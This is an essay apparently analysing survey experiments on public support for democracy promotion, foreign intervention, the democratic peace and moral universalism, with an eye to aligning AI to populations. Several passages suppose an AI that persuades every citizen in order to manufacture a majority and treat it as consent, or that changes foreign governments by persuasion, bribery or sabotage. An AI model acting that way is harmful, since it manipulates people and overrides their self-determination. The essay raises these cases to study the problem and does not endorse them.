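*China's challenge to the Western-led international order* (Turcsányi, Toettoe and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence that people separate countries from political systems. Its surveys reached more than 80,000 people in 56 countries between 2020 and 2022. How much people liked the United States was almost unrelated to how much they liked democracy. People who liked China were somewhat less keen on democracy, but the correlation was weak (−0.2, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation). Opinions of China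 depended mainly on its political values in the West, while elsewhere they depended more on its foreign policy, its importance to the local economy and how well people thought the Chinese live.

A country's rising popularity in polls is poor evidence that people want its political system. A Kenyan may like China because it built a railway but still insist on voting for her own president. Another may want American-style elections but dislike almost everything America does abroad.

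### Liking a system and agreeing to have it installed

People who admire another country's values have not agreed to let that country impose them, even if the change would cost them nothing and they would like the result. They may want to choose when to adopt the values and who leads the change, or they may distrust a country that imposes its values on others. They may also prefer their own country's values to those of either country a survey asked them to compare.

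That last possibility is a problem for the messaging experiment, because respondents had to choose between a Chinese and an American model and could not say they preferred their own country's system or something else. The 84 percent who chose the American political model may include Spaniards who would rather keep Spain's system.

The conjoint experiments have a different gap. Respondents chose a country to live in, as if they were moving, and did not have to consider how their own country would change its system. An Egyptian could prefer a country with free elections and still oppose a revolution because she fears what would happen during the transition.

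None of these questions mentioned who would bring about the change. This matters especially for democracy, because people who want free elections want to choose their own rulers, and a foreign power that overthrows their government makes the first choice for them. It can partly make up for this by leaving voters free to reject what it has set up. Iraqis, for example, could vote for a constitution based partly on Islamic law that many Americans disliked. If a foreign power installed one-party rule, voters could not later reject it, even if most people had liked the idea at first.

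Consent also depends on how people came to give it. If two short videos can move a third of an audience from one model to the other, an AI that could talk to every citizen could create a majority for its users' system and then treat that majority as permission. The people might sincerely agree, but if they did so because they wrongly believed that the system included free speech, they would not have consented to the system they were going to get.

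To measure consent, researchers would have to ask people about both a political system and how it would be introduced. They could describe the same new system to everyone, then tell one randomly chosen group that their own parliament would adopt it after a referendum, another that a foreign government would require it in return for aid, and a third that a foreign power would install it without a vote. Each group would also need the option of keeping the present system. If, hypothetically, 70 percent accepted the system after a referendum and 25 percent accepted it from a foreign power without a vote, then 45 percent of the population would like the system but object to having it imposed. An AI that counted only how many people liked the system would wrongly count that 45 percent as consenting to its imposition.

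## Experiments on why Americans support promoting democracy

An American who wants her government to promote democracy in Iran may want Iranians to be free. She may also want an Iran that cooperates with the United States, or want to hurt a government she hates. All three motives would lead her to give the same answer in a poll, but if a pro-American dictator replaced the Islamic Republic, only the first would give her a reason to keep supporting democracy promotion there. Researchers have tried to separate such motives by randomly varying the arguments people read or the countries they judge.

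### Appeals to values and to interests

An experiment published in 2013 tested whether giving people a reason to promote democracy raises their support for it. The researcher randomly divided 1,602 members of an American survey panel into four groups. One group read that promoting democracy benefits the receiving country, another that the United States has a moral responsibility to do it, and a third that it serves American interests. The control group read no argument.

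None of the arguments increased support among the public as a whole. Yet respondents generally believed that promoting democracy was good for both the other country and the United States.

Values and interests may still matter despite this result. Someone who already thinks that democracy promotion helps other countries learns nothing from reading that it does, so her support may not change even if it depends on that belief. With only about 400 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed an effect smaller than about 7 percentage points.

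Democratic values did motivate Americans with a cosmopolitan outlook, who cared about the welfare of people in other countries and thought that America's position as a world leader gave it a duty to promote democracy. National pride did not explain their support, so they were probably not just trying to make other countries more like their own. But they could still end up imposing democracy on people they sincerely cared about, without asking what those people wanted.

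### Which dictatorships people would act against

If Americans only wanted other people to live in democracies, it should matter little to them whether a dictator is an American ally, since his people are unfree either way. In *The Effects of Autocratic Characteristics on Public Opinion Towards Democracy Promotion Policies*, Escribà-Folch, Muradova and Rodon tested how alliances and eight other features of autocracies affected views on promoting democracy among 1,464 American volunteers aged 18 to 65. The conjoint experiment ran in May and June 2016. Each person saw six pairs of invented autocracies, whose features varied at random across 2,592 possible combinations. Respondents read that all of these governments had recently restricted people's rights even more severely, and that American officials were studying how best to promote democracy there.

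Each respondent sees two hypothetical countries side by side. In one, for example, a single leader from the military holds unconstrained power and there are no elections. The regime has ruled a mostly Muslim population for 25 years. The country exports oil, has a weak military, and is neither an ally nor an important trade partner of the United States. The respondent says yes or no to each of three policies: sending troops to change the regime, imposing sanctions, and funding pro-democracy groups such as parties, media and civil society organisations. She then does the same for the other country.

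Across all the invented countries, respondents chose aid 53 percent of the time, sanctions 45 percent and military force 13 percent. The country described above resembles Libya under Muammar Gaddafi or Iraq under Saddam Hussein. The researchers used their results to predict support for acting against four types of real regime, and this type had the highest predicted support for both force and sanctions.

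Alliances and elections had the largest effects. Respondents were less willing to use force or sanctions against American allies and regimes that let opposition parties run in elections, and more willing to give them democracy aid. A strong military reduced support for force and aid but had little effect on support for sanctions. Respondents were more willing to use force against unconstrained leaders, regimes that had ruled for 25 years, and mostly Muslim countries. Oil exports increased support for sanctions and probably for force.

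#### A poor match with what works

Escribà-Folch and colleagues compared these preferences with research on real interventions and found that people favoured coercion where it was least likely to produce democracy. Foreign pressure on a regime dominated by one man tends to end in another dictatorship, internal conflict or a failed state. Sanctions are less effective against oil exporters and more effective against allies, but respondents wanted to spare allies. Two of the few American military interventions that led to democracy, in Panama in 1989 and Haiti in 1994, were in allied countries.

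Support for democracy aid matched the research better. Such aid is more likely to work in countries with regular elections, small militaries and links to the West, and respondents were more willing to send it there. But alliances mattered so much that a country resembling Saudi Arabia, a monarchy with no competitive elections, attracted more support for aid than one resembling Tanzania, where opposition parties had competed for years.

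#### Punishment or optimism

The researchers had predicted much of this pattern from image theory, which holds that people judge foreign countries by how similar to their own and how threatening they seem. On this view, people support force and sanctions partly to punish hostile outsiders. But a wish to spread democracy could produce some of the same answers. People ruled by one unconstrained general have a lot to gain from a change of government, and a respondent who hasn't read the research may think removing him would be enough. To distinguish punishment from optimism, the researchers would have had to ask what respondents expected each policy to achieve.

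The effect of alliances is harder to explain by a wish for democracy alone. Still, respondents were especially willing to fund pro-democracy groups in allied countries, so they seem to have wanted friendly dictatorships to change too, but by gentler means. An AI acting on these answers might pay for opposition newspapers in Saudi Arabia while imposing sanctions on an equally repressive government that was not an ally.

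Conservatives accounted for most of the extra support for coercing Muslim countries, while liberals accounted for the extra support for coercing unconstrained leaders. A single estimate for the whole public mixes these two reactions.

### Deciding whom to arm

Governments that promote democracy also help dictators. After Egypt's military coup in July 2013, security forces killed hundreds of peaceful protesters, and the Obama administration suspended part of its military aid to Egypt. It restored the aid within two years, citing an insurgency with ties to the Islamic State.

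Williamson (2025), in *Who Gets the Guns?*, tested how Americans weigh such choices by running the same basic experiment in four surveys between 2016 and 2024, with 7,257 respondents in total. Respondents read about a friendly foreign government whose army would benefit from American money and training. The government was randomly described as either a democracy known for respecting human rights or an autocracy known for abusing them. Respondents also read either that its army was fighting a terrorist group that had killed Americans or that there was no direct threat to American security in the country.

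Support for aid was 16 points higher for the democracy than for the autocracy. The terrorist threat raised support by 9 points. Respondents were more willing to arm a democracy with no terrorists than an autocracy fighting a group that had killed Americans. In the 2024 survey, Williamson varied democracy and human rights separately, and a good human rights record had a somewhat larger effect than democracy. This is consistent with the Gallup polls, in which Americans rank promoting human rights above building democracies.

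In the second survey, Williamson randomly set the cost of the aid at $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, and the amount made little difference to the results. Perhaps respondents cared more about who received the aid than about what it cost. All three amounts may also have sounded like a lot of government money, since respondents would not have to pay the bill themselves.

The terrorist threat reduced people's preference for arming the democracy over the autocracy from 21 points to 12. Most of the reduction was among internationalists, whom Williamson defined as people who want the United States to take a more active role in world affairs. The table shows the democracy's lead over the autocracy in support, in points.

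| Survey | Internationalists, no threat | Internationalists, terrorist threat | Isolationists, no threat | Isolationists, terrorist threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 35 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| March 2017 | 30 | 14 | 19 | 21 |
| April 2019 | 25 | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| December 2024 | 15 | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| All four combined | 21 | 8 | 19 | 15 |

Internationalists are also the Americans most likely to want democracy promotion to be an important part of foreign policy. In surveys between 2019 and 2024, about seven in ten of them supported both promoting democracy and working with authoritarian governments to fight terrorism. They appear to want more democracy in the world but to give security a higher priority.

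The difference between internationalists and isolationists is less certain than the general preference for democracies. Williamson noticed the difference while exploring the first survey and then looked for it in the later ones. It appeared in the second and third, though neither result was statistically significant alone, and it had almost disappeared by 2024.

Preferring to arm democracies is also different from wanting to create them. Someone may refuse to arm a dictator because she doesn't want to share responsibility for what his soldiers do, but be content to let his country keep its form of government. This is compatible with toleration, because she is withholding help rather than interfering. She may also think democracies make safer partners. Respondents read that every government had been a reliable partner, which should have weakened that motive but may not have removed it.

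### Interfering in foreign elections

Before Guyana's election in 1968, American officials had to choose between a communist they distrusted, Cheddi Jagan, and a prime minister with authoritarian habits, Forbes Burnham. They helped Burnham with campaign money and a large loan for the rice industry. He won, became an authoritarian ruler and later sided with communist countries.

*The Meddling American Voter?* (Levin and Musgrave, 2023) studied what Americans think of such interference. In five experiments in autumn 2020, respondents read about an imaginary foreign election and said whether they would approve of American action to support one of the parties. Three experiments used about 930 people from an online survey marketplace, and two used 1,000 people from a national election survey. The table gives the average answers. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

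| Party that the United States would help | Sample | Approve (%) | Disapprove (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports democracy, in a democracy or a dictatorship | Online | 49 | 23 | 28 |
| Favours American policies but opposes democracy | Online | 42 | 31 | 27 |
| Favours the United States, and may or may not support democracy | Online | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Supports democracy, in a country that is already democratic | Election survey | 36 | 24 | 40 |
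| Favours the United States, with Russia possibly helping the other side | Election survey | 31 | 25 | 44 |

More people approved than disapproved in every scenario, so Americans have no taboo against interfering in other countries' elections. But no scenario had majority approval on average. Interference on behalf of a party that opposed democracy was only 7 points less popular than interference for one that supported it. The two scenarios differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people who approve of interference don't care much whether it helps democracy.

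Support was highest when democratic values and American interests favored the same party. In the third scenario in the table, approval was 13 points higher if the pro-American party was also the democratic one. The Chicago Council's 2005 survey had a similar result. Fifty-four percent said the United States should not support a country becoming a democracy if its people were likely to elect an Islamic fundamentalist leader, while 32 percent said it should. Yet most people in the same survey would have accepted an Iraqi constitution based partly on Islamic law if Iraqis voted for it. Some Americans may be willing to accept another country's vote when they dislike the result, but unwilling to help make such a vote possible.

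Approval of American interference also rose, by about 9 points, when respondents read that there was overwhelming evidence of Russian involvement in the election. The strategic importance of the country holding the election had no significant effect. Respondents seem to have cared more about opposing Russia than about what the United States could gain or lose in that country.

#### Protecting democracies and creating them

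Americans may be more willing to protect a democracy than to create one, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, approval of helping the pro-democracy party was about 9 points higher when the country was a long-standing democracy than when it was a new one. In another, respondents were roughly as willing to help a democratic challenger defeat a dictatorship as to help a democratic government keep out a would-be dictator. If people only wanted to preserve what other countries already had, they should have been less willing to help the challenger.

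#### The effect of politics at home

In the experiment about protecting a democracy, approval was about 10 points lower among people who answered after the November 2020 US election than among those who answered before it. The drop was largest among Democrats, independents and women, while approval apparently did not change among Republicans and men. Levin and Musgrave had expected approval to rise, and their results don't explain why it fell.

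Recent polls show that events have a larger effect on support for promoting democracy. In November 2025, YouGov found that 63 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans thought the United States had a responsibility to actively promote democracy around the world. By early March 2026, after the raid on Caracas and the first strikes on Iran, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think so. The wording of the question was the same, so it can't explain the reversal.

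### Helping, hostility and weak interest

Some of these results do suggest that respondents want people in other countries to live under better governments. Cosmopolitan Americans supported democracy promotion out of concern for foreigners. Respondents wanted to fund pro-democracy groups even in allied dictatorships, where a change of government could end the alliance. In the first election scenario, nearly half would have helped a democratic party when they had read nothing about American interests.

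Concern for foreigners can also outweigh self-interest. Levin and Musgrave (2025) varied the purpose of interference and found that Americans were more likely to approve of meddling in an election when the purpose was humanitarian, such as preventing atrocities, than when it was to protect American leadership or economic interests. Respondents usually preferred meddling in an election to more forceful methods such as a coup, but a humanitarian purpose raised support for coups and sanctions more than it raised support for meddling. Support also depended heavily on whether the victims shared the respondent's religion.

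In all of these cases, it was easy to imagine that someone in the other country wanted American help, whether supporters of a democratic party, activists who needed money, or people in danger of being killed. The results are therefore evidence that Americans want to help people who share their values or who are in danger, but much weaker evidence that they want to convert people who reject those values.

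Hostility explains other results better. Respondents were more willing to use force against Muslim countries than against Christian ones with equally undemocratic governments, which a wish to spread democracy can't explain. Nor can it easily explain why Russian involvement mattered to them but the importance of the country did not, although some may have thought American help would cancel out unfair Russian help.

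People can also favour forceful intervention without being especially attached to democracy. In an online experiment about human rights abuses, Americans who favoured centralised power and deference to authority were more willing than others to send peacekeeping troops, but less willing to support public criticism or humanitarian aid. Whether the abusive government was democratic made little difference to respondents' answers.

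An AI motivated by hostility would not reliably promote democracy. It would have no reason to continue once the hostile government was gone, even if another dictator had replaced it. It might also do more than a wish for democracy would justify, such as continuing to punish a country that had already held free elections.

A third group of results suggests that many Americans care only a little about democracy promotion either way. In *Foreign policy begins at home* (2019), Christiansen, Heinrich and Peterson varied where in the United States people would feel its effects. Respondents were more supportive of grants to promote democracy when the money would benefit firms and organisations in their own area. The researchers also asked about cutting development aid to punish a country that was becoming less democratic. When the cuts would eliminate local jobs, fewer people were neutral and more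 were opposed.

The foreign country's need for democracy was the same wherever the jobs were, so at least some people's support depended on what happened near home. They may still have cared about foreigners, since someone who wants to defend democracy abroad may reasonably not want her neighbours to lose their jobs for it.

In the election experiments, 26 to 44 percent of respondents answered "not sure," which is also consistent with weak interest. But respondents knew almost nothing about the imaginary countries, and some of those who were unsure may have been sensibly cautious about interfering in them.

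A public's weak interest in spreading its values abroad limits what it will support today, but would do little to protect other societies from an AI that could change them without threatening anyone's job.

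## Experiments on the use of force in democracies and autocracies

Democracies rarely, if ever, fight wars against each other, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. One possible reason is that voters dislike attacking other democracies. Researchers have tested this by describing a dangerous foreign country to people and randomly varying its form of government. Similar experiments can show how much opposition to force falls when an attack has legal approval, kills few people or is almost certain to succeed.

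### Why people spare democracies

Tomz and Weeks (2013), in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, asked American and British respondents whether they would support a military strike against a country that was close to building a nuclear weapon. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Respondents in both the United States and Britain were substantially less willing to attack the democracy.

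Tomz and Weeks also asked about threat, morality, cost and the chance of success. People saw the democracy as less of a threat than the autocracy and had stronger moral objections to attacking it. Among Americans, threat mattered most. Expectations about cost and failure were not the main reason people were more reluctant to attack the democracy. Not wanting to pay for wars or fight in them can't explain this difference by itself, because that would make voters reluctant to attack any country, whatever its government.

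These results show that a country's political system affects people's willingness to attack it, but they don't show that people would attack a country to spread their own system. The strike would destroy a weapons programme but leave the dictator in office. If an AI could make his bombs useless, people who supported the strike out of fear would no longer have a reason to attack him.

#### What the word "democracy" brings to mind

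Respondents who are told that a country is a democracy may assume more about it than that it holds elections. In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) found little support for the argument that Americans are reluctant to attack democracies because they imagine them as mostly white. They reanalysed the data that some researchers had used to make this argument. In one survey, only 16 percent of respondents guessed that an unnamed democracy was likely to be majority white, compared with 6 percent for a non-democracy. Telling people the country's racial make-up also did not significantly change the effect of democracy on support for an attack.

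In later experiments, Tomz and Weeks varied democracy and human rights separately. They found that a country's treatment of its citizens affected public support for using force against it much more than its form of government did.

*We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are* reports a similar experiment with 4,002 American adults in September 2023. All of them read about a democracy that was about to acquire a nuclear bomb, and half also read that it "imprisons or tortures some of its citizens because of their beliefs". This raised support for a strike on its nuclear sites by about 11 percentage points. Among respondents who read about the abuses, 46 percent would attack an American ally and 47 percent would attack a country that was not an ally. In Escribà-Folch and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Americans were less willing to use force against allied dictatorships. Perhaps an alliance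 reassures people less when the ally is about to acquire a nuclear bomb.

The strike would not free any prisoners, so the extra support can't simply reflect a wish to rescue people. The researchers found that violations made the country seem more threatening and an attack seem more moral. Their description of the country would also fit a society whose courts jail people for blasphemy and whose citizens mostly approve. Respondents did not learn what the country's own people thought of its laws, so those who would tolerate such a society could not express that view.

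### The Chinese public and foreign democracies

If living in a democracy teaches people not to attack other democracies, citizens of an autocracy should be less reluctant to attack them. Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, tested this in China. Respondents read about a country that was six months from having a nuclear bomb it could use against China, and whose conventional forces were half as strong as China's. Bell and Quek randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was a Chinese ally and whether it traded heavily with China.

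Of those who read about a democracy, 32.9 percent favoured Chinese participation in a strike, compared with 38.8 percent of those who read about a non-democracy. An alliance with China reduced support by about the same amount, from 38.5 to 33.3 percent. Trade made almost no difference.

Chinese people might understand "democracy" differently from Westerners. To check, Bell and Quek looked at respondents more likely to know how Westerners use the word, such as those who spoke a foreign language or had recently travelled abroad. The effect of democracy was mostly similar or smaller in these groups, so a different understanding of the word probably doesn't explain the result, though travel abroad is only a rough guide to what someone means by it.

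#### United Nations approval

Researchers ran another experiment with 4,214 Brazilians and 5,744 Chinese in 2013, and with another 2,500 Chinese in 2015. Respondents read that "Country B" would soon have a nuclear bomb, and that "Country A" would almost certainly defeat B in a war and could destroy its nuclear sites. The researchers randomly varied whether B was described as a democracy and whether the United Nations had authorised A to use force. The table shows the percentage who said A should attack.

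| Survey | Democracy, UN approval | Non-democracy, UN approval | Democracy, no UN approval | Non-democracy, no UN approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2013 | 38 | 47 | 26 | 31 |
| China, 2013 | 54 | 56 | 45 | 49 |
| China, 2015 | 58 | 58 | 44 | 49 |

In both Brazil and China, UN approval affected support for an attack more than whether the target was a democracy. UN approval raised support by about 14 points in Brazil, 8 in the first Chinese survey and 12 in the second. Brazilians were about 8 points less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy. Chinese respondents were only about 3 points less willing, and the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers looked separately at cases with and without UN approval.

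The researchers assigned UN approval at random, so accounting for it should not change the average effect of democracy. But splitting the respondents into smaller groups makes a small effect harder to detect, so the results don't establish that Chinese people care about UN approval and not about democracy. The 2015 estimates are consistent with anything from a 7-point reluctance to attack democracies to a 2-point preference for attacking them. Bell and Quek's result of about 6 points is within that range but just outside the range for 2013.

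The two experiments also used different scenarios. Bell and Quek described a threat to China itself and said that the democracy showed every sign of remaining one. The other experiment changed a word or two in a story about two unnamed countries. A brief mention of democracy in a story about other countries could easily have less effect.

UN approval may also mean something different in China, which can veto any Security Council authorisation of force. Chinese respondents who read that the UN has approved an attack can infer that their government did not block it, and may then see less need to consider what kind of country the target is. In the two Chinese surveys, making the target a democracy reduced support by 4 or 5 points without UN approval and by 2 points or less with it, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

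#### Students in three countries

In *The microfoundations of normative democratic peace theory*, Bakker (2020) found no effect of the opponent being a democracy on support for using force, even among Americans. The participants, 745 university students in the United States, Russia and China, imagined advising their government during a dispute over uranium fields to which both sides had a reasonable claim. Bakker described how the other country's government worked without calling it a democracy or an autocracy, because those words might make it sound good or bad.

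American students were more willing to attack than Russian or Chinese students, whatever the opponent's form of government. The Americans averaged 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.7 for each of the other groups. Hawkishness, a general belief in the need for force, best predicted willingness to attack, and the link was strongest among Americans. Values such as tolerance and trust, which students in all three countries held on average, made no difference to the decision.

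Bakker's results suggest that people in earlier experiments may have reacted to the word "democracy" rather than to how the country was run, but the evidence is weak. About 370 students read about each type of government, which is probably too few to detect an effect as small as the one Bell and Quek found. The students also rated the supposedly democratic country only 4.5 out of 7 on average for how democratic it was, so the description may have been too mild to influence them. And predicting support for an attack from a general belief in force comes close to measuring the same attitude twice.

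#### What the Chinese results could mean

*Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* concludes that researchers need to rethink how public opinion contributes to the democratic peace. If Chinese citizens are as reluctant as Americans to attack democracies, public opinion alone can't explain why democracies don't fight each other. Perhaps people everywhere share this reluctance, but elected leaders have to heed it more than autocrats do. An AI aligned to the Chinese population might then treat foreign democracies with more restraint than the Chinese government would.

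Alternatively, Chinese citizens may not care how a threatening country is governed. An AI acting for them would then treat a dangerous democracy and an equally dangerous dictatorship alike. Such near-indifference to political systems would fit the China Pulse survey, in which respondents liked democratic Taiwan much more than communist Vietnam.

Which of these readings is right matters less for judging whether Chinese people want to impose their system on other countries. Chinese respondents as a whole were no more willing to attack democracies than non-democracies in any of these experiments. One might expect them to be more willing if they wanted to use force to spread one-party rule. This evidence is indirect, because no one asked them about replacing a foreign government. They may also have avoided answers that seemed politically risky.

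### Russia's invasion and Chinese views on Taiwan

In *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024) tested whether news of another country's war changes Chinese support for using force. They surveyed 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 a year later. Everyone read an extract from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The control group read about a Chinese festival. Others read about Russia's invasion alone, the invasion and Western sanctions, or the invasion and Western military measures to help Ukraine.

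In both years, reading only about the invasion raised support for using force against Taiwan by about 8 percentage points. Support in the control group was slightly below half in 2022 and about 57 percent in 2023, but the question was worded differently in the two years. People who also read about Western military measures were less supportive than those who read only about the invasion, and their support was not clearly higher than the control group's. Reading about sanctions had a weaker effect than reading about military measures.

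The military news therefore seems to have cancelled an increase in support without pushing it below its usual level. In 2023, this was true of support for an outright invasion of Taiwan, but support for limited military pressure to force unification stayed higher than in the control group even after people read about the West's military response. Some respondents may have looked for a less dangerous way to achieve unification. Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge that the festival story could have put the control group in a peaceful mood, which would exaggerate the effect of the invasion news.

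#### Success matters more than cost

The invasion news made respondents more confident that force would succeed and less hopeful about a peaceful solution. Both changes help explain the rise in support, while beliefs about military and economic costs explained less than 5 percent of it. Aksoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which military costs did not affect Chinese people's approval of their government's foreign policy decisions.

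If this pattern is general, an AI that made success certain would increase Chinese support for force more than one that only reduced the losses from using it. But the researchers did not randomly vary how likely success was, so people who came to support war more for another reason may then have persuaded themselves that China would win.

#### Why Taiwan says little about spreading values

Most people who want China to take Taiwan think the island already belongs to China. Aksoy and colleagues describe a widespread belief that China fights only righteous wars, and protecting the country's territory counts as righteous. Someone who holds this belief can support an invasion of Taiwan without wanting to change how Brazil is governed.

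Taiwan's political system is not the source of the dispute either, since China also claimed the island when Taiwan was a dictatorship. A Chinese nationalist might have been just as eager to take it then, so his support for taking it today is poor evidence that he objects to democracy.

Support for using force against other countries might be more sensitive to losses. People often accept great sacrifices for land they consider part of their homeland, but they might accept very few to export a political model to Africa. Still, if China conquered Taiwan and abolished its elections, it would be imposing its system on the people there, even if Chinese citizens had supported the war only to gain territory.

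### American casualties and foreign civilians

For *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger asked 3,000 Americans in August 2017 to imagine that the United States had invaded a country called Esor. In every version of the scenario, the aim was to topple Esor's government and install one that would not tolerate terrorists. Some respondents read that terrorists in Esor were about to launch a major attack on the United States, and others read that there was no evidence of any threat. A control group read neither statement.

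Support for the invasion was much higher when there was a threat, by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The war would have replaced Esor's government either way, so changing the regime was evidently not the only reason many people supported it. The same is true of the Americans who supported invading Iraq only if it had weapons of mass destruction.

Dill and Schubiger then asked respondents to choose between pairs of air attacks that differed in their target, their contribution to victory, the number of civilians they would kill and how much those civilians were helping Esor's war effort. Air attacks planned in advance put few American soldiers at risk, so these choices show what people want when that risk is low. Even then, respondents were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose an attack on a military commander or a military power plant than one on a civilian member of the government.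 They also preferred attacks that would kill fewer civilians and attacks that contributed to victory, but victory was not their overriding concern.

These preferences match some of the main rules of international law, although the survey never mentioned law. They match moral theory less closely. Some philosophers argue that a civilian who makes weapons for an unjust war has less claim to protection than one who takes no part in it, but respondents did not consistently make that distinction.

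The respondents also compared overall strategies for the war. The strategies differed in the number of American troops, enemy troops and civilians who would die, in economic cost, and in the likelihood of success. Keeping American military casualties low was the only consideration that outweighed the legal and moral ones when they conflicted.

If an AI could fight without soldiers, Americans would no longer have to accept more civilian deaths to protect their troops. The wars they chose might then be less deadly for foreigners, but Americans would also lose one of their strongest reasons to avoid war.

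### How much opposition remains

In every version of the experiment in Brazil and China, Country A was almost certain to win, so the results measure opposition to attacks that were expected to succeed. Without UN approval, 74 percent of Brazilians opposed attacking a democracy. Opposition fell by less than a third, to 53 percent, when the target was a non-democracy and the UN had approved the attack. In China, the same changes reduced opposition from 55 to 44 percent in 2013 and from 56 to 42 percent in 2015.

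Those who remained opposed rejected an attack even to stop a country from building a nuclear bomb, so many of them would presumably also reject attacking a harmless country to change its values. But their objections were not necessarily principled. Respondents were told that Country A would win, but not how many people would die, what the war would cost or what would happen afterwards. A Brazilian could believe this and still expect the war to kill thousands of people.

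UN approval is hard to classify because it can meet either a practical or a principled objection. It removes a practical objection when it persuades people that a war is wise or that other countries will share the burden. Other people may object on principle that no country has the right to attack without permission, but the permission they require comes from the UN, not from the people who would live under the new system. If the UN approved, an AI acting for these objectors could impose values on a society that had refused them.

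The purpose of an attack can also change what people will accept. In the RealClear poll, mass killing by a dictator raised support for intervention. An AI that could stop such killings without causing any deaths would probably have even more support. That support might not extend to changing the country's form of government if the killing had stopped and its people wanted to keep the old one.

Most of the moral concerns in these experiments were about who would get hurt. A person who objects to war only because of its victims would have no reason to object if an AI changed a foreign government by persuasion, bribery or sabotage, without killing anyone.

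## Moral universalism: whom people would help and whose rules they think right

People can want to help foreigners without wanting to change how they live. Suppose a country is short of food and jails people for blasphemy, with the approval of most citizens. One outsider would send food and try to get the law repealed. Another would send as much food but leave the law alone, because she thinks a blasphemy law can be right for a society that believes in it.

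Either outsider could be called a "universalist", because the word has two meanings. Altruistic universalism means caring as much about strangers or foreigners as about one's own group. Moral objectivism is the belief that a moral question has the same right answer in every culture. Both outsiders are altruistic universalists, but only the one who wants the law repealed is an objectivist about blasphemy. Someone else might be just as sure that the law is wrong but care little about the people living under it.

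### Sharing money with strangers and foreigners

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (*Universalism*, 2025) measured altruistic universalism with the Global Universalism Survey. Between September 2020 and February 2021, interviewers questioned about 64,000 people in 60 countries that contain 85 percent of the world's population. Respondents imagined that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in their own currency, and had to divide all of it between two other people who were equally well off.

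Each respondent answered two questions about dividing the money between someone close to them and a random stranger from their own country. The closer person could be a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Respondents then divided another $1,000 between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

Suppose an American splits the money $700 to $300 between a friend and a stranger, and $600 to $400 between a neighbour and a stranger. The strangers get 30 and 40 percent, so her domestic score is the average, 35. If she then gives $800 to a fellow American and $200 to a foreigner, her foreign score is 20. Her combined score is the average of the domestic and foreign scores, 27.5. Someone who always splits equally scores 50, and someone who always gives everything to the closer person scores 0.

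The scores can also be read as the relative weights that people put on others' welfare. Suppose she gives weight *a* to the closer person's welfare and weight *b* to the more distant person's. If doubling what someone receives always does them the same amount of good, her best choice is to give the closer person a share of *a* / (*a* + *b*). Her $800 to $200 split then implies that she gives a compatriot's welfare four times the weight of a foreigner's.

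The survey doesn't measure how much people care about anyone, because multiplying both weights by ten leaves the split unchanged. A woman who gives half her income to foreign charities and a man who has never given away any money could both score 50. An AI that knew only that a population scored 50 could not tell whether its members wanted to help everyone or no one.

#### National averages

People in China, India and Israel shared an average of about 26 percent with the more distant person, while people in Ethiopia shared 46 percent. Cappelen and colleagues plot the American average without printing the number. It is the 19th highest of the 60, just above Britain's and just below the Netherlands'.

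The separate national scores for sharing with foreigners also appear only on a graph, but the average across countries was 37.5, which means that people in a typical country gave $625 to a compatriot and $375 to a foreigner. Western Europeans gave foreigners a relatively large share. People in East Asia, North Africa and the Middle East were more even-handed when both recipients came from their own country.

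A person's country explains only 8.4 percent of the variation in combined scores, though some of the rest is measurement error. Across the whole sample, about 26 percent of people split the money equally every time, while 17 percent gave the more distant person a fifth or less. An AI aligned to any of these populations would act for people who disagree widely about how much foreigners should count.

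#### Reversed answers

In 11 percent of decisions, respondents gave more to the more distant person. Some may have meant to, but Cappelen and colleagues found signs that many of these answers had been recorded or understood the wrong way round. For example, among people who gave strangers most of the money, those who gave more were less likely to have helped a stranger in the past month. The researchers therefore reversed the answers of 6.8 percent of respondents, most of whom had consistently favoured the more distant person.

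The correction makes little difference to most of the findings, but without it India would move from third-lowest in the ranking to the top, and the United States would fall to about the middle. China ranks last with or without the correction.

The money was imaginary, which is another reason for caution. However, people with a score of 50 were about 6 percentage points more likely than people with a score of 0 to say they had recently helped a stranger. In earlier tests in the United States, people divided real money in much the same way as imaginary money, and universalists gave less to local community organisations and more to national or international ones.

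### Favouring one's own group as a moral view

People might favour their own group out of habit or affection while believing they should treat everyone equally. To check, the researchers asked half the respondents how they would divide the money if they did what they thought was morally right. The average share given to the closer person was about 63 percent, and these respondents gave only 0.6 percentage points less than the other respondents did.

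VoxEU's *Moral universalism*, a summary by the same researchers, concludes that most of the worldwide variation in universalism reflects disagreement about what is right. Some people think they owe more to their families or compatriots, while others think they owe everyone the same. An AI that acted on people's moral ideals would therefore treat foreigners only slightly better than one that followed their ordinary behaviour.

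Living in a democracy may make people a little more universalist. Cappelen and colleagues compared age groups that had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Spending a lifetime at the top of a ten-point democracy scale, rather than at the bottom, was associated with a combined score about 4 points higher. This gives an AI at most a weak reason to spread democracy for the sake of altruism, because the effect is small and is not statistically significant without the correction for reversed answers. Among migrants, how democratic their home country was had no significant relationship with how much they shared with foreigners.

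### What universalists want their governments to do

The same survey asked people whether their government should focus on helping the poor at home rather than abroad, and whether it should focus on having a strong military. Universalists were more willing to help the global poor and less keen on a strong military. How much people shared with foreigners predicted both views better than how much they shared with strangers at home.

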